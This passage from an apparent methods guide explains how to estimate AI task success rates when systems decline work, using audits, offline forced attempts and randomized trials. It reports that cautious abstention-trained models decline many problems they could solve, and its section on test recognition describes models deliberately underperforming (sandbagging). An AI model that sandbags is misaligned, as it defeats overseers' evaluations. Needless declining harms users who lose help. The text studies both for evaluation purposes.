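| 100 | 9.6 points | 2.9 points | 60 |
| 300 | 5.5 points | 1.7 points | 180 |
| 830 | 3.3 points | 1.0 point | 498 |

To choose a sample size, the operator can turn the formula around:

audits needed = (1.96 × share declined / desired margin)² × s × (1 − s)

where s is a guess at the success rate on declined cases, and 0.5 is the cautious choice. Halving the margin takes four times as many audits. The share declined also enters as a square, so a system that declines 10% of its cases instead of 30% needs only a ninth as many for the same overall margin. (The table and the formula slightly overstate the margin when the audit covers a large part of the declined cases.)

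The audit also measures how well the system chooses what to decline. Here it declined an estimated 1,800 tasks that it would have failed and accepted 350 that it did fail, so it avoided 84% of its potential failures.

### Following up people who don't answer

Survey statisticians have used this design since 1946, when Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published a method for following up with people who don't return a questionnaire. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* describes the method as mailing a cheap questionnaire to everyone in the sample, then sending interviewers to a random subsample of those who didn't reply. Because interviews are expensive, Hansen and Hurwitz used the costs and expected response rates to calculate how large the subsample should be.

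The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, used the method in 2004. *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Smith, 2006) reports that after about ten weeks, interviewers had completed 2,162 interviews and had 2,171 cases still open. They kept a random 1,086 of the open cases, dropped the rest, and spent about ten more weeks on the ones they kept. Each interview from the subsample then counted twice. The late respondents were more likely to live in large cities, have a college degree and work full time, so a survey that stopped after ten weeks would have under-represented such people.

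Follow-up rarely reaches everyone. Smith also describes a 1995 survey in Chicago that followed up about a quarter of its nonrespondents and got answers from only 40% of those. The problem should be smaller for an AI operator, who controls whether the system attempts a case, but the user may still leave, the system may give up partway, or a supervisor may cancel the attempt. Suppose a supervisor cancels 30 of the 300 audited tasks because they look dangerous, and the system would have failed all 30. Dropping them gives a success rate of 120 out of 270, or 44%, instead of 40%. The evaluator should keep them in the denominator and report the range from 40% (all 30 fail) to 50% (all 30 succeed).

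### Dividing the audit between borderline and hard tasks

The 3,000 declined tasks may differ a lot. Suppose 2,000 are borderline and 1,000 are hard, and the operator audits 250 borderline tasks and 50 hard ones. The system succeeds on 125 of the borderline tasks and 10 of the hard ones. Pooling the results gives 135 out of 300, or 45%, which is too high because the audit sampled a larger share of the borderline tasks.

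| Type of declined task | Declined | Audited | Successes | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 2,000 | 250 | 125 (50%) | 8 | 1,000 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 50 | 10 (20%) | 20 | 200 |

The weighted total is 1,200 out of 3,000, or 40%.

The margin on that 40% is 5.5 points, the same as 300 audits gave without dividing the tasks by type. Dividing them removes the chance of drawing too many of one type, but the operator audited so few hard tasks that the noise in their success rate cancelled this benefit. Auditing the two types in proportion to their numbers, 200 and 100, would have given a margin of 5.3 points.

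The most precise split makes the number of audits in each group proportional to the number of tasks times the standard deviation of their outcomes. For a success rate s, the standard deviation is √(s(1 − s)), which is 0.5 for borderline tasks and 0.4 for hard ones. The best ratio is therefore 1,000 to 400, or 214 borderline tasks and 86 hard ones, which improves on proportional sampling by less than a tenth of a point. The gain is small because the standard deviation stays between 0.4 and 0.5 for success rates from 20% to 80%.

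Costs can change this more. If an audit of type h costs c, the best number of audits is

number of audits ∝ number of tasks × standard deviation / √c

Suppose a failed hard task takes so long to clean up that auditing a hard task takes four times as much work as auditing a borderline one. The ratio becomes 1,000 to 200, so 250 borderline audits and 50 hard ones is the right split after all. This split takes as much work as 450 borderline audits. With the same amount of work, proportional sampling would allow only 225 audits, with a margin of 6.1 points.

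These formulas require success rates that the operator doesn't know before the audit. A small pilot can estimate them, but only roughly, since 20 pilot audits of hard tasks might well find anywhere from one success to eight. Proportional sampling is a sensible default unless the costs clearly differ.

### Stripe's reversed blocks

Stripe processes online payments, and its fraud system, Radar, blocks those that look fraudulent. A blocked payment can't lead to a dispute, so Stripe can't observe whether it was fraudulent. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk by Michael Manapat published in 2018, explains how the company dealt with this.

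The simplest version lets through a random 5% of the payments that Radar would have blocked. Manapat illustrates it with made-up figures. Of a million payments, 100,000 have a fraud score above 50, the threshold for blocking, and Stripe lets 5,000 of these through. Of those, 4,000 prove fraudulent and 1,000 legitimate, so a fifth of the blocks would have been mistakes. Each payment in the sample represents 20 that scored above 50, so the model would have stopped an estimated 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds score below 50 and go through as usual. The model's *recall*, the share of all fraud that it catches, is therefore 80,000 out of 90,000, or 0.89.

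The same 5,000 payments also help train the next model. In Manapat's example, a model retrained a year later with the same method performs much worse than the original because its training data were collected while the first model was blocking payments. Giving each reversed block a weight of 20 in training restores the missing fraud in roughly its true proportion.

The later design lets through a smaller share of payments as the score rises. Manapat reasons that a payment with a score of 51 could be fraudulent or legitimate, while one with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraud, so letting it through costs money and reveals little. He imagines a risk team that budgets $10,000 a month for losses from fraud it deliberately lets through and wants to spend most of it near the threshold. In his examples, a payment with a score of 55 has a 30% chance of going through, one with 65 has a 20% chance,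 and one with 100 has perhaps 1 chance in 1,000 or 10,000.

Stripe logs the score, the probability and both decisions for each payment. It can use that record to test any number of other rules, such as blocking payments that score above 62, whereas an A/B test compares only the versions that ran.

The steep curve made the estimates unstable, though. Stripe tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, and both jumped whenever a payment with a weight of 10,000 entered or left it. The allocation formula suggests that a gentler curve would work better. A payment with a 99% chance of being fraudulent has an outcome with a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for one at even odds, and the expected loss from letting it through is about twice as large. Under the formula, the even-odds payment should therefore be sampled about seven times as often. The steep curve lowers the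 sampling rate from 30% to 1 in 10,000, a factor of 3,000. This reduces fraud losses, but by the formula, the savings are far too small to justify how much noisier the estimates become.

Manapat adds that the sampled events must be independent. A fraudster whose card fails may try it ten times in a row, so the operator should let the whole payment session through or none of it. An AI operator has the same problem with users who rephrase a declined request, and can solve it by drawing one random number per user or conversation. The margin of error then depends more on the number of users than on the number of tasks. If 300 audited tasks come from 100 users with three tasks each, and outcomes for the same user have a correlation of 0.5, the audit is as informative as one of 150 independent tasks.

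It isn't clear whether Stripe still reverses blocks at random. A later article, Stripe's *How we built it*, reports that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, but it doesn't explain how Stripe determined which blocked payments were legitimate. Even with an error rate this low, many of the declines can be mistakes. The article also puts fraud at roughly 1 in 1,000 payments. If both figures describe the same payments, Radar wrongly blocks about as many payments as there are frauds, so about half or more of the payments it blocks are legitimate.

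### Using predictions to make do with fewer audits

An operator can afford outcomes for only a few hundred declined tasks, but a model can predict the outcome of all 3,000 at little cost. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. For declined cases, the estimate is

average prediction over all declined cases − average of (prediction − outcome) over audited cases

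Suppose a predictor labels 1,500 of the 3,000 declined tasks, or 50%, as successes. It labels 150 of the 300 audited tasks as successes, but the system succeeds on 120. The predictor overestimates the success rate on the audited tasks by 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all declined tasks is 50% minus 10 points, or 40%.

This is the doubly robust formula with an acceptance probability that the operator chose. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same approach to combine AI ratings with a sample of human ones. Kim points out that the estimate stays valid no matter how bad the predictions are, because the evaluator knows the sampling probability. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace their formula to survey sampling, where it is called the difference estimator.

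Bad predictions can still make the estimate less precise, because the margin depends on how much the predictor's errors vary instead of how much the outcomes vary. Suppose the predictor predicted success on 96 of the 120 audited tasks that succeeded and on 54 of the 180 that failed. It was right 74% of the time, but its errors have a variance of 0.25, compared with 0.24 for the outcomes, so using the predictions widens the margin from 5.5 points to 5.7.

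*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the predictions by a weight, which is close to zero when they are uninformative. The best weight here is 0.48, which reduces the margin to 4.8 points, the same as auditing 395 tasks without predictions. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning. When there are many more predictions than outcomes, the number of outcomes needed falls by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between predictions and outcomes. R² is 0.24 in this example, so 228 audits with predictions would give about the same margin as 300 without them.

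Estimating the weight from the same few audits adds noise. For normally distributed data, *No Free Lunch* (2025) finds that one version of PPI++ beats ignoring the predictions only if their correlation with the outcomes exceeds 1/√(n/2 − 2), where n is the number of real outcomes. This threshold is 0.08 for 300 audits and 0.21 for 50.

A simpler way to use predictions is to group the declined tasks by predicted outcome before sampling. If the operator audits 150 tasks predicted to succeed and 150 predicted to fail, the success rates are 64% and 16%, and the margin is again 4.8 points. With yes-or-no predictions, grouping the tasks and correcting with the tuned weight use the same information, so doing both would add nothing.

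Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on datasets where people had already judged every AI answer, revealing only the judgments for the answers each method selected. They sorted the answers into ten groups by automatic score and sampled each group in proportion to its size. Adding the best fixed correction of this kind then reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Unequal sample sizes sometimes helped more, but could increase the error when a group had confident scores but varied human judgments. They recommend starting with proportional sampling and a simple weighted average. That also seems right for a first audit of declined cases, when nobody yet knows how good the predictor is.

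More elaborate designs choose which cases to audit based on the predictor's uncertainty about each one. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, make the sampling probability proportional to that uncertainty, then weight the results to correct for the unequal probabilities. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores lead to extreme probabilities and noisy estimates, and moves the probabilities towards uniform sampling to remedy this. Liu and colleagues adapted that method to 19 question-answering systems. It beat uniform sampling within the same procedure for 18 of them, but beat proportional sampling by score group for only four.

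Using uncertainty to choose which declined cases to audit is also risky because the most readily available uncertainty score is the system's own confidence, which the audit is partly meant to check. If the system wrongly predicts with high confidence that it would fail a whole category of work, almost none of those cases will be audited and the error will go unnoticed. Giving every eligible declined case a minimum sampling probability, say 2%, prevents this.

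Allocating audits by prediction quality brings only modest gains. In Kim's calculations, sampling more heavily where AI ratings predict human ones poorly reduced the number of human ratings needed by at most 12.9%, with an R² of 0.8 for one kind of item and 0.1 for the other. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, the saving was barely 2%.

### Choosing which outcomes to reveal for rare, severe losses

A success rate counts a late refund and a deleted database as one failure each. Someone worried about the database may care more about *conditional value-at-risk*, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) works out which missing outcomes, if observed, would most narrow the possible range of this average.

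The method starts with a sensitivity assumption, a limit on how far the odds of an outcome can differ between observed and hidden cases with the same features. If the limit is a factor of two and half of the observed cases fail, between a third and two thirds of the hidden ones may fail. Each hidden case then gets a score:

value of revealing a case = width of that range × difference the outcome makes to the loss above a severity cutoff / cost of revealing it

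The evaluator reveals the highest-scoring cases first. If the cutoff for declined tasks is $500, a refund that could lose at most $50 scores zero, however uncertain its outcome. A database migration scores high even if it would probably go well.

Mansouri tested the ranking on loans with known repayment outcomes, hiding about 55% of the outcomes in 20 different ways. The loss was the squared error of the predicted probability of default. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes in order of score removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity at a fixed cutoff, compared with 16% when the same share was revealed at random. Choosing the cases with the most uncertain predictions can work poorly, because a predicted probability near 50% produces nearly the same squared error whether the borrower repays or defaults. Learning the outcome of such a case therefore removes little ambiguity.

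However, Mansouri's method is for outcomes that already exist, such as those recorded for patients who went to another hospital, and the paper distinguishes these from the outcomes of actions that nobody took. A declined task has no outcome until someone lets the system try it. An operator can still use the score to set sampling probabilities, but should keep them above zero for every eligible task. An operator who sampled only the top-scoring tasks would have to rely on the sensitivity assumption alone for the rest.

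The ranking also prioritizes auditing the tasks where failure would do the most damage, which are the worst ones to try on real users. The operator should instead use the score to choose which of these tasks to attempt offline.

### Limits on experimenting with real users

An audit can find no harm even when some declined cases would cause it. If 1% of declined cases would end in serious harm, an audit of 300 would still find none about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Zero harms in 300 cases is therefore compatible with a rate near 1%, or about 30 of the 3,000 declined tasks. In general, the 95% upper limit after n cases without harm is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 harmless cases. Each type of task has its own limit. If the audit includes only 50 hard tasks and finds no harm among them, the rate for hard tasks could still be almost 6%.

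The audit leaves some users worse off. If staff solve 90% of declined tasks, they would have finished 270 of the 300 audited ones. The system finished 120, so without a backup 150 fewer tasks get finished. A person who checks each result before it takes effect can turn most of these failures into delays. The evaluator has to grade the system's attempt before that person corrects it, because otherwise the audit measures their combined work. If staff then complete the failed tasks, the evaluator can see how both the system and staff did on the same cases, although staff who have read the system's attempt may work differently from staff who start fresh.

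Some actions, such as sending a payment or telling a customer that a product is safe, can't be undone after a check. A person has to approve these beforehand, and the audit grades what the system was about to do. Overriding a decline may also change a language model's effort on the task. Offline attempts have the same problem.

Users whose cases enter the audit are taking part in an experiment, and the system has predicted that it will serve them badly. A general notice that a service uses AI doesn't tell them that. It seems fairer to ask users in advance whether the system may attempt requests it would normally pass to a person, and to let them reach a person at any point. Asking for consent can also affect the result. If the 60% of users who agree account for 1,800 of the 3,000 declined tasks, the audit provides no direct evidence about the other 1,200, which are 12% of the whole log. Asking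 before the random draw at least shows exactly which cases the audit can represent. A user's consent also doesn't cover other people whom a failure might hurt, such as the recipient of a wrong email.

Outcomes can take a long time to arrive. Cardholders may need two months to notice and dispute a fraudulent payment, so in Manapat's example Stripe leaves out the most recent 60 days when it trains and validates a model. The evaluator should fix the waiting period in advance and keep unfinished cases in the count. Suppose that after two weeks 100 audited tasks have succeeded, 170 have failed and 30 are still open. The success rate on declined tasks is then between 33% and 43%, and the overall rate is between 76.5% and 79.5%, before sampling error. Dropping the open tasks would overstate the success rate if slow tasks fail more often. After a long wait, the result may describe a version of the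 system that the operator has already replaced.

Some cases should never enter the audit. Requests that the system should refuse, such as one for another customer's address, are already excluded from the average. Other cases count toward the average but are too dangerous to accept at random, such as a request for advice from someone with chest pain or for an irreversible change to a hospital's records. Their sampling probability is zero, so the evaluator has to use worst-case bounds for them.

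Suppose 300 of the 3,000 declined tasks are too dangerous to attempt. The operator audits 300 of the remaining 2,700, and the system again succeeds on 120.

| Group | Share of offered tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as usual | 70% | 95%, observed |
| Declined, eligible for the audit | 27% | 40%, give or take 5.5 points |
| Declined, never attempted | 3% | Unknown, from 0% to 100% |

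The counterfactual success rate is between 77.3% and 80.3%, depending on how many of the 300 dangerous tasks, which nobody attempted, would have succeeded. Sampling error adds about 1.5 points at each end, so the full range is 75.8% to 81.8%. An evaluator who wants a single number can leave out the dangerous tasks and report 79.7% (7,730 out of 9,700), but should state that the figure covers 97% of the offered tasks.

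The operator should write the exclusion list before the audit starts, using only what is known about a case before the draw, and publish the share of cases excluded alongside the result. Otherwise a vendor could hide poor results by classifying whatever its system does badly as too dangerous to test. A buyer who sees a large excluded share should ask why each category was excluded.

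## Making a model attempt declined tasks offline

A live audit has to leave out tasks that are too dangerous to try on real users, such as the 300 in the last example. An operator can copy those tasks into a closed test environment and have the system attempt them there, with no option to decline and no way for its work to reach anyone. If it succeeds on 90 of the 300, the counterfactual success rate is about 78.2%, whereas the live audit could only narrow it to between 77.3% and 80.3%.

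Evaluators can seldom test human professionals with *offline forced attempts* like these. A surgeon who turns down a patient can't operate on a copy of them. A lawyer could write a brief for a case she had refused, but it would take weeks, and she would remember refusing it. With software, an evaluator can restore the system to its state when the task arrived and rerun the system as often as needed.

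Exams are an exception, because students can answer questions they would have skipped. Some exams let students choose which questions to answer. Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993) explain that scoring these exams fairly requires adjusting for differences in difficulty between the chosen sets, which depends on how well students would have done on the questions they didn't choose. Students often score lower on the more popular questions. Those questions may be harder than they look, or weaker students may choose them, and the chosen answers alone can't show which. Wang, Wainer and Thissen (1995), in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*, therefore had students choose questions and then answer all of them. Even then, students may not try as hard on a question they wanted to skip.

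Offline failures don't harm users, so only the cost of computing and grading limits the number of attempts. The operator of the hypothetical system could run all 3,000 declined tasks. The operator should replace tools that act on the world, such as payments and email, with harmless stand-ins, and keep the time limits and grading standard of live use. It should also rerun a random sample of accepted tasks under the same conditions to check whether offline results resemble live ones.

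### Four ways to get an answer

| Method | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the option to decline and rerun the task | Success of the same model with no way to decline | A model trained to decline may do so anyway |
| Instruct the model to answer | Success of the same model under that instruction | The wording may change the quality of the work |
| Grade an answer that the system wrote and then withheld | Success of the attempt the user would have received | The system must finish an answer before it decides |
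| Have another version of the model attempt the task | Success of that other version | The versions may differ in skill |

Grading withheld answers is the best method where those answers are available. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which the model always writes an answer and a separate confidence estimator withholds it if confidence is too low. If the operator stores the withheld answers, the evaluator can grade them without rerunning anything. This also avoids the bias that arises when a system declines because its draft is poor, since the evaluator grades that same draft. A buyer could reasonably ask a vendor to keep withheld answers for grading.

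Most agents decline before they have a finished answer, so the evaluator has to rerun the task. Removing the option to decline is easy if it is a handoff tool or an "I don't know" choice in a menu. But a model that learned to decline in training may still write that it doesn't know, even when the prompt doesn't offer that option.

An instruction such as "give your best answer" may not overcome that habit either. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 language models that a wrong answer would lose between 1 and 100 points, a right one would earn 1, and "I don't know" would score 0. The models almost never abstained on grade-school mathematics, whatever the penalty, and never did on medical exam questions. Some models did respond to the instructions on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o abstained on 5% of questions with no stated penalty and on 21% with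 a penalty of 100. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the experiment tested whether instructions make models decline more, not less, but it suggests that an evaluator shouldn't assume an instruction has worked.

The evaluator should therefore count the remaining declines and, as with cancelled attempts in a live audit, report a range instead of dropping them. If the system succeeds on 108 of 300 declined tasks and still declines 30, its success rate is between 36% and 46%.

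Rerunning a declined task while still letting the model decline measures its success rate with retries, not how often it would have been right if forced to answer on the first run. Mohamadi and colleagues did this with a small model trained on logic puzzles. On a single run, it solved 77.5% of the puzzles and declined 19.5%. When they repeated each declined puzzle until the model answered, up to 64 runs, it solved 92.5% and declined 0.5%. The retries added answers for 19% of all the puzzles and correct answers for about 15%, so about 79% of the new answers were right.

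To get that first-run figure, the evaluator has to have the model continue from the point where it declined, as in a live audit. This requires a copy of the model's conversation, files and reasoning up to that point.

### Contracts with known outcomes

In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, a correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and half of the contracts were solvable. The researchers knew which half because they had already had the models attempt all 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a public set of coding problems, without the option to decline. They kept the 271 tasks that every model solved and the 193 that every model failed. Each series contained nine tasks, and the experiment used each of the 512 possible arrangements of solvable and unsolvable tasks once.

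Because the researchers also knew how the declined contracts would have turned out, they could tell whether a model's profit rose because it chose better or because it accepted less. With half of the contracts solvable,

profit per offered contract = ½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

A model earns nothing if it accepts every contract and 50 cents per contract if it chooses perfectly. Suppose its confidence scores have an AUROC of 0.65, which is only somewhat better than guessing. With a low threshold, it might accept 97% of the solvable contracts and 91% of the unsolvable ones, earning 3 cents per contract. If it raises the threshold until it accepts half of all contracts, it might accept 61% of the solvable and 39% of the unsolvable ones, earning 11 cents. Its recorded success rate rises from 52% to 61%, even though its scores rank the contracts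 as before.

The Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5, which earned more mainly by accepting fewer contracts, roughly followed this pattern. Their AUROC rose only slightly between the first contract and the ninth, and for several smaller models it fell. Every model's average stated confidence of success was still above 50% on the ninth contract. All the models were risk-averse and mostly accepted or declined based on whether their stated confidence passed a threshold, so a modest drop in confidence could greatly reduce acceptances.

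The design may have encouraged models to decline. Models saw results only for the contracts they accepted, so they were learning from selective labels, although the researchers had outcomes for the declined contracts too. The prompt also included an instruction to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence, but no matching warning about declining work the models could do.

The offline outcomes have limits too. The models attempted the tasks under a plain prompt that didn't mention penalties or earlier contracts. The researchers also left out the 676 tasks on which the models' results differed, and those outcomes may be the hardest to predict. When they added GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, they had to replace tasks whose known outcomes didn't hold for the new models.

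Forced attempts can also be used to test rules for giving up midway. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models attempt 499 software repairs with up to 70 tool calls each, and asked each model after every call how likely it was to succeed. Because the models kept working whatever their confidence, an evaluator could use records like these to test almost any stopping rule, such as giving up if confidence is below 30% after 20 calls. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure after submitting their work than after the first call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, partly because their confidence slowly rose on tasks they went on to fail. For those models, waiting longer before deciding whether to give up might lead to worse decisions.

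### What a cautious model gives up

Mohamadi and colleagues trained models to abstain using a method called Reinforced Hesitation. During training, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses a fixed number of points. If a wrong answer loses 10 points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above 10/11 (about 91%).

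Several copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, were each trained with a different penalty on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. The copies were then tested on 2,538 other problems, with 16 runs per problem. The copy with no penalty almost always answered, and 88.6% of its answers were correct. The copy with a penalty of 10 got 95.8% of its answers correct but declined 34.4% of the time.

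The share of all problems that the cautious model got right is its coverage times its accuracy when it answered:

65.6% × 95.8% = 62.9%

The always-answering model got 88.5% of all problems right. The cautious model's recorded success rate was therefore 7 percentage points higher, but the share of problems it solved was almost 26 points lower. Out of 2,538 problems, it gave about 650 fewer right answers and 220 fewer wrong ones. That trade-off is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

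A penalty of 1 gave a much better tradeoff. The model with this penalty gave about 130 fewer wrong answers than the model that always answered, and only about 22 fewer right ones. When it answered, it was correct 93.3% of the time.

To check whether the models declined the right problems, the researchers looked at how the always-answering model did on the declined problems. They counted a problem as declined if a model abstained in at least half of its 16 runs. The fourth column below follows from the always-answering model's 88.5% success rate on all the problems and isn't in the paper.

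| Penalty for a wrong answer | Problems declined | Always-answering model on the declined problems | Always-answering model on the other problems | Penalized model when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 33.6% | 92.0% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 200 | 41.4% | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 321 | 54.8% | 93.4% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 878 | 75.2% | 95.5% | 95.8% |

If the penalized models had declined at random, the always-answering model would have solved about 88.5% of the declined problems. It solved a smaller share in every row, so the penalized models were declining harder problems than average. But it solved about 660 of the 878 problems that the most cautious model declined, or about three quarters.

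The last two columns show that on the problems the most cautious model usually answered, the always-answering model was right 95.5% of the time, almost as often as the cautious model itself. Nearly all of the rise in the recorded rate from 88.6% to 95.8% therefore comes from leaving out the declined problems, not from greater skill. The comparison is approximate because the last column counts individual runs and the others sort whole problems.

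Results on medical questions were similar. A penalty of 1 raised a model's accuracy on the questions it answered from 50.1% to 59.3%, and the model declined 2,020 of 4,183 questions in at least half of its runs. The always-answering model was right on 37.6% of the declined questions, which implies that it was right on about 62% of the rest.

### Why another version is only a proxy

The always-answering model is a better stand-in for the cautious model than most, because the MATH models started from the same partly trained copy, used the same training problems, and differed only in the penalty. But the 75.2% in the table is the success rate of a model trained with no incentive to decline. The cautious model might do better or worse if it had to answer.

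The results for the penalty of 1 suggest that the models differ. The always-answering model solved about 52 of the 154 problems that the penalized model usually declined. If the penalized model had solved none of those 154 and the two models had been equally good at everything else, it would have finished about 52 problems behind. It finished only about 22 behind, so it either did better on other problems or solved some of the 154 in runs where it answered.

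Some of the logic puzzles suggest that the cautious model may have been able to solve puzzles it declined. The always-answering model solved one puzzle on every run, while a cautious model with a penalty of 10 declined it 72% of the time. In one published example, the cautious model follows the same reasoning as the always-answering model but gives up one step before the solution. Forcing the cautious model to attempt the puzzles it declined would show how often it could solve them.

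The choice of stand-in also affects the estimate. Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after TruthRL, another training method that rewards a correct answer with 1 point, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. Training changed both the models' answers and their decisions about when to abstain. Across nine combinations of models and question sets, the trained models corrected more wrong answers than they introduced, with an average net gain of about 5% of the questions they answered. An evaluator who used the pre-TruthRL model as the stand-in would therefore probably underestimate what the trained model could do.

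After a product upgrade, version 5 of a support agent may decline a task that version 4 solves. Version 5 may have lost the ability to solve it, or may just be more cautious. The evaluator can't tell which without making version 5 attempt the task.

### Changed effort and changed prompts

An offline attempt can give a model more time or more reason to try hard than it would have had in live use. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 responses in which models gave up on logic puzzles. The stated reason was effort in 59% of them (such as "this is taking too long"), the puzzle being too hard in 23%, and reaching a contradiction in 14%. The models had a limit of about 4,000 tokens (pieces of text) per puzzle, and the prompt told them to answer "I don't know" if they couldn't reach a clear answer within it. A forced attempt with a limit of 40,000 tokens would probably solve more of these puzzles, but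 the results would describe a system with a larger token budget.

Evaluators may also have to weaken a model to run the test. Barkan and colleagues turned off hidden reasoning in the contract experiment because a model that reasons before it responds can solve a short coding task while deciding whether to accept it. Their results therefore describe the models without an ability they would often have in live use. In the software-repair experiment, the researchers told models they were being judged on their predictions, not their success, but asked them to try their best. Success rates under these instructions may differ from those under an ordinary request.

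The sample of accepted tasks helps to detect such differences. Suppose the system succeeded on 95% of them in live use but succeeds on only 90% offline. Offline conditions may make its work worse, perhaps because a stand-in tool returns less information than the real one. Or the system may have accepted those tasks partly because its first attempt was going well, an advantage that a fresh attempt lacks. Restarting from the state at the moment of acceptance, instead of from the beginning, separates the two explanations. Even if live and offline results match on accepted tasks, they might differ on declined ones, which may depend more on the tools or the time limit.

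The test environment also has to match the one the model had when it declined the task. Suppose an AI support agent declined a question in January, and staff then wrote a help page that answers it. If the evaluator reruns the question in March with the current help pages, the agent can copy the answer, which wasn't available in January.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may work differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. It could notice invented names, a payment system that never charges anyone, or the lack of an option to decline. The model might then take more care than usual or deliberately underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

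Barkan and colleagues argue that overconfidence makes sandbagging easier to detect, because a model has to know which questions it can answer to reach a chosen score. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 problems but believes it can solve 80, and it wants to score 50. It deliberately fails 30 of the 80. If it picks those 30 at random, it loses about 22 of the 60 it could have solved and scores about 38. They expect such shortfalls to be significant and probably detectable in current models, but their experiments measured confidence, not sandbagging. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and they warn that calibration could improve rapidly.

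Using real tasks from the log, with their original wording and files, removes some of the clues that the model is being tested. Comparing live and offline results on accepted tasks can reveal a general change in behaviour, but not underperformance limited to the kinds of task the model usually declines, because the log has no live outcomes for those.

### Outcomes that depend on someone else

An offline attempt ends when the system produces its output, but the outcome that matters may depend on what a user does next. A support agent may give correct instructions for resetting a router, but the customer may misread them or give up. If the agent gives correct instructions in half of the declined conversations, and 80% of those customers would have followed them successfully, the offline success rate is 50%, but the agent would have solved only 40% of the problems.

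Longer conversations are harder to reproduce, because the agent may ask questions offline that aren't in the log, and the real customer isn't there to answer them. A person or another model can play the customer, but the result then depends on how realistically they do it. Offline attempts are most trustworthy when the work can be checked without a user, as with a program that must pass a set of tests.

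*Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (Kamat, 2026) examined 2,997 cases, across 457 tokens, in which an automated cryptocurrency trading system declined to buy a token. Kamat could use records of each token's later price because tokens continue to trade after the system rejects them, whereas a rejected loan applicant leaves no record of repayment.

But the later price doesn't show what the declined trade would have earned, because buying the token might have pushed its price up, or the order might not have gone through. Suppose a token's price rises 10%, from $1.00 to $1.10. If the system's own order would have raised the purchase price to $1.04, and its sale would have brought in only $1.06, the trade would have gained about 2% before fees. Kamat states this distinction and reports only how often follow-up records exist, without estimating what the rejected trades would have earned. Kamat's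 data show how the real market moved without the system's trade, whereas an offline attempt produces the system's own work but not a real user's response to it.

Even with this simpler kind of follow-up, only 48.6% of the rejections had a record with the same token, time and reason. In October 2026 Kamat added a correction saying the data hadn't come from the sampling schedule the paper describes. About a quarter of the rejections happened before the price tracker took its first sample. The tracker also kept only one record per token, so a new rejection ended the follow-up of the previous one. An AI operator who stores one record per user instead of one per task could lose earlier declines in the same way.

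Some declined AI tasks do resemble the trading case. If a model declines to forecast an election, the result still becomes known and doesn't depend on the forecast. The evaluator can later ask the same model for a forecast and grade it, as long as the model can't access information from after the date it declined.

For most tasks, an evaluator can use a live audit to correct offline results in the same way as a model's predictions. Suppose the system succeeds offline on 46% of the 3,000 declined tasks. In a live audit of 300 of them, it succeeds on 120, compared with 138 of the same 300 offline. That 6-point gap lowers the estimate from 46% to 40%. If the live and offline results disagree on only 30 of the 300 tasks, the margin of error is 3.5 points, compared with 5.5 for the audit alone. For tasks that were too dangerous to audit, the evaluator has to assume that the gap between offline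 and live results is the same.

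## Assigning hard cases at random

Audits and offline attempts both begin after the system has declined a case, so the evaluator needs a log that identifies every decline. A randomized trial assigns each case to an *arm*, such as the AI system or a team of staff, before the system sees it. The system may still decline the case, whether or not the log records it, but the case stays in its arm. Because assignment is random, the arms start with a similar mix of cases. If their results differ by more than chance would explain, the assignment caused the difference.

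A trial can also show whether users do better when their cases go to the system first or straight to a person. The result depends on more than the system's skill, since a case it declines may reach staff late, when the user is already annoyed.

### Setting up the trial

1. Define a hard case without using the system's own judgment.
2. Grade each case as it arrives, before anyone knows its arm.
3. Sort the hard cases into groups, or *strata*, by type and difficulty, and assign them at random within each group.
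4. Send each case to its arm, and let the system decline if that arm allows it.
5. Grade every assigned case at the same deadline, including the fallback outcome of each declined one.
6. Compare the arms as assigned, whoever ended up handling the cases.

This way of comparing arms is called *intention-to-treat analysis*. The name comes from medical trials, where a patient assigned to a drug counts in that drug's results even if they never take it.

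Evaluators should not use the system's confidence or past refusals to decide which cases are hard. Otherwise, a system with too little confidence on simple billing questions would fill the trial with them, and an upgrade would change the set of cases as well as the results. Instead, two people who haven't seen the system's decisions can rate the difficulty of each request, or the evaluator can predict it from how often staff solved similar cases in the past. That prediction should use cases from outside the trial, because a prediction fitted to the staff arm's results would match those results more closely than the AI arm's. Both methods measure difficulty for people, so some of these cases may be easy for the system.

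### A trial with three arms

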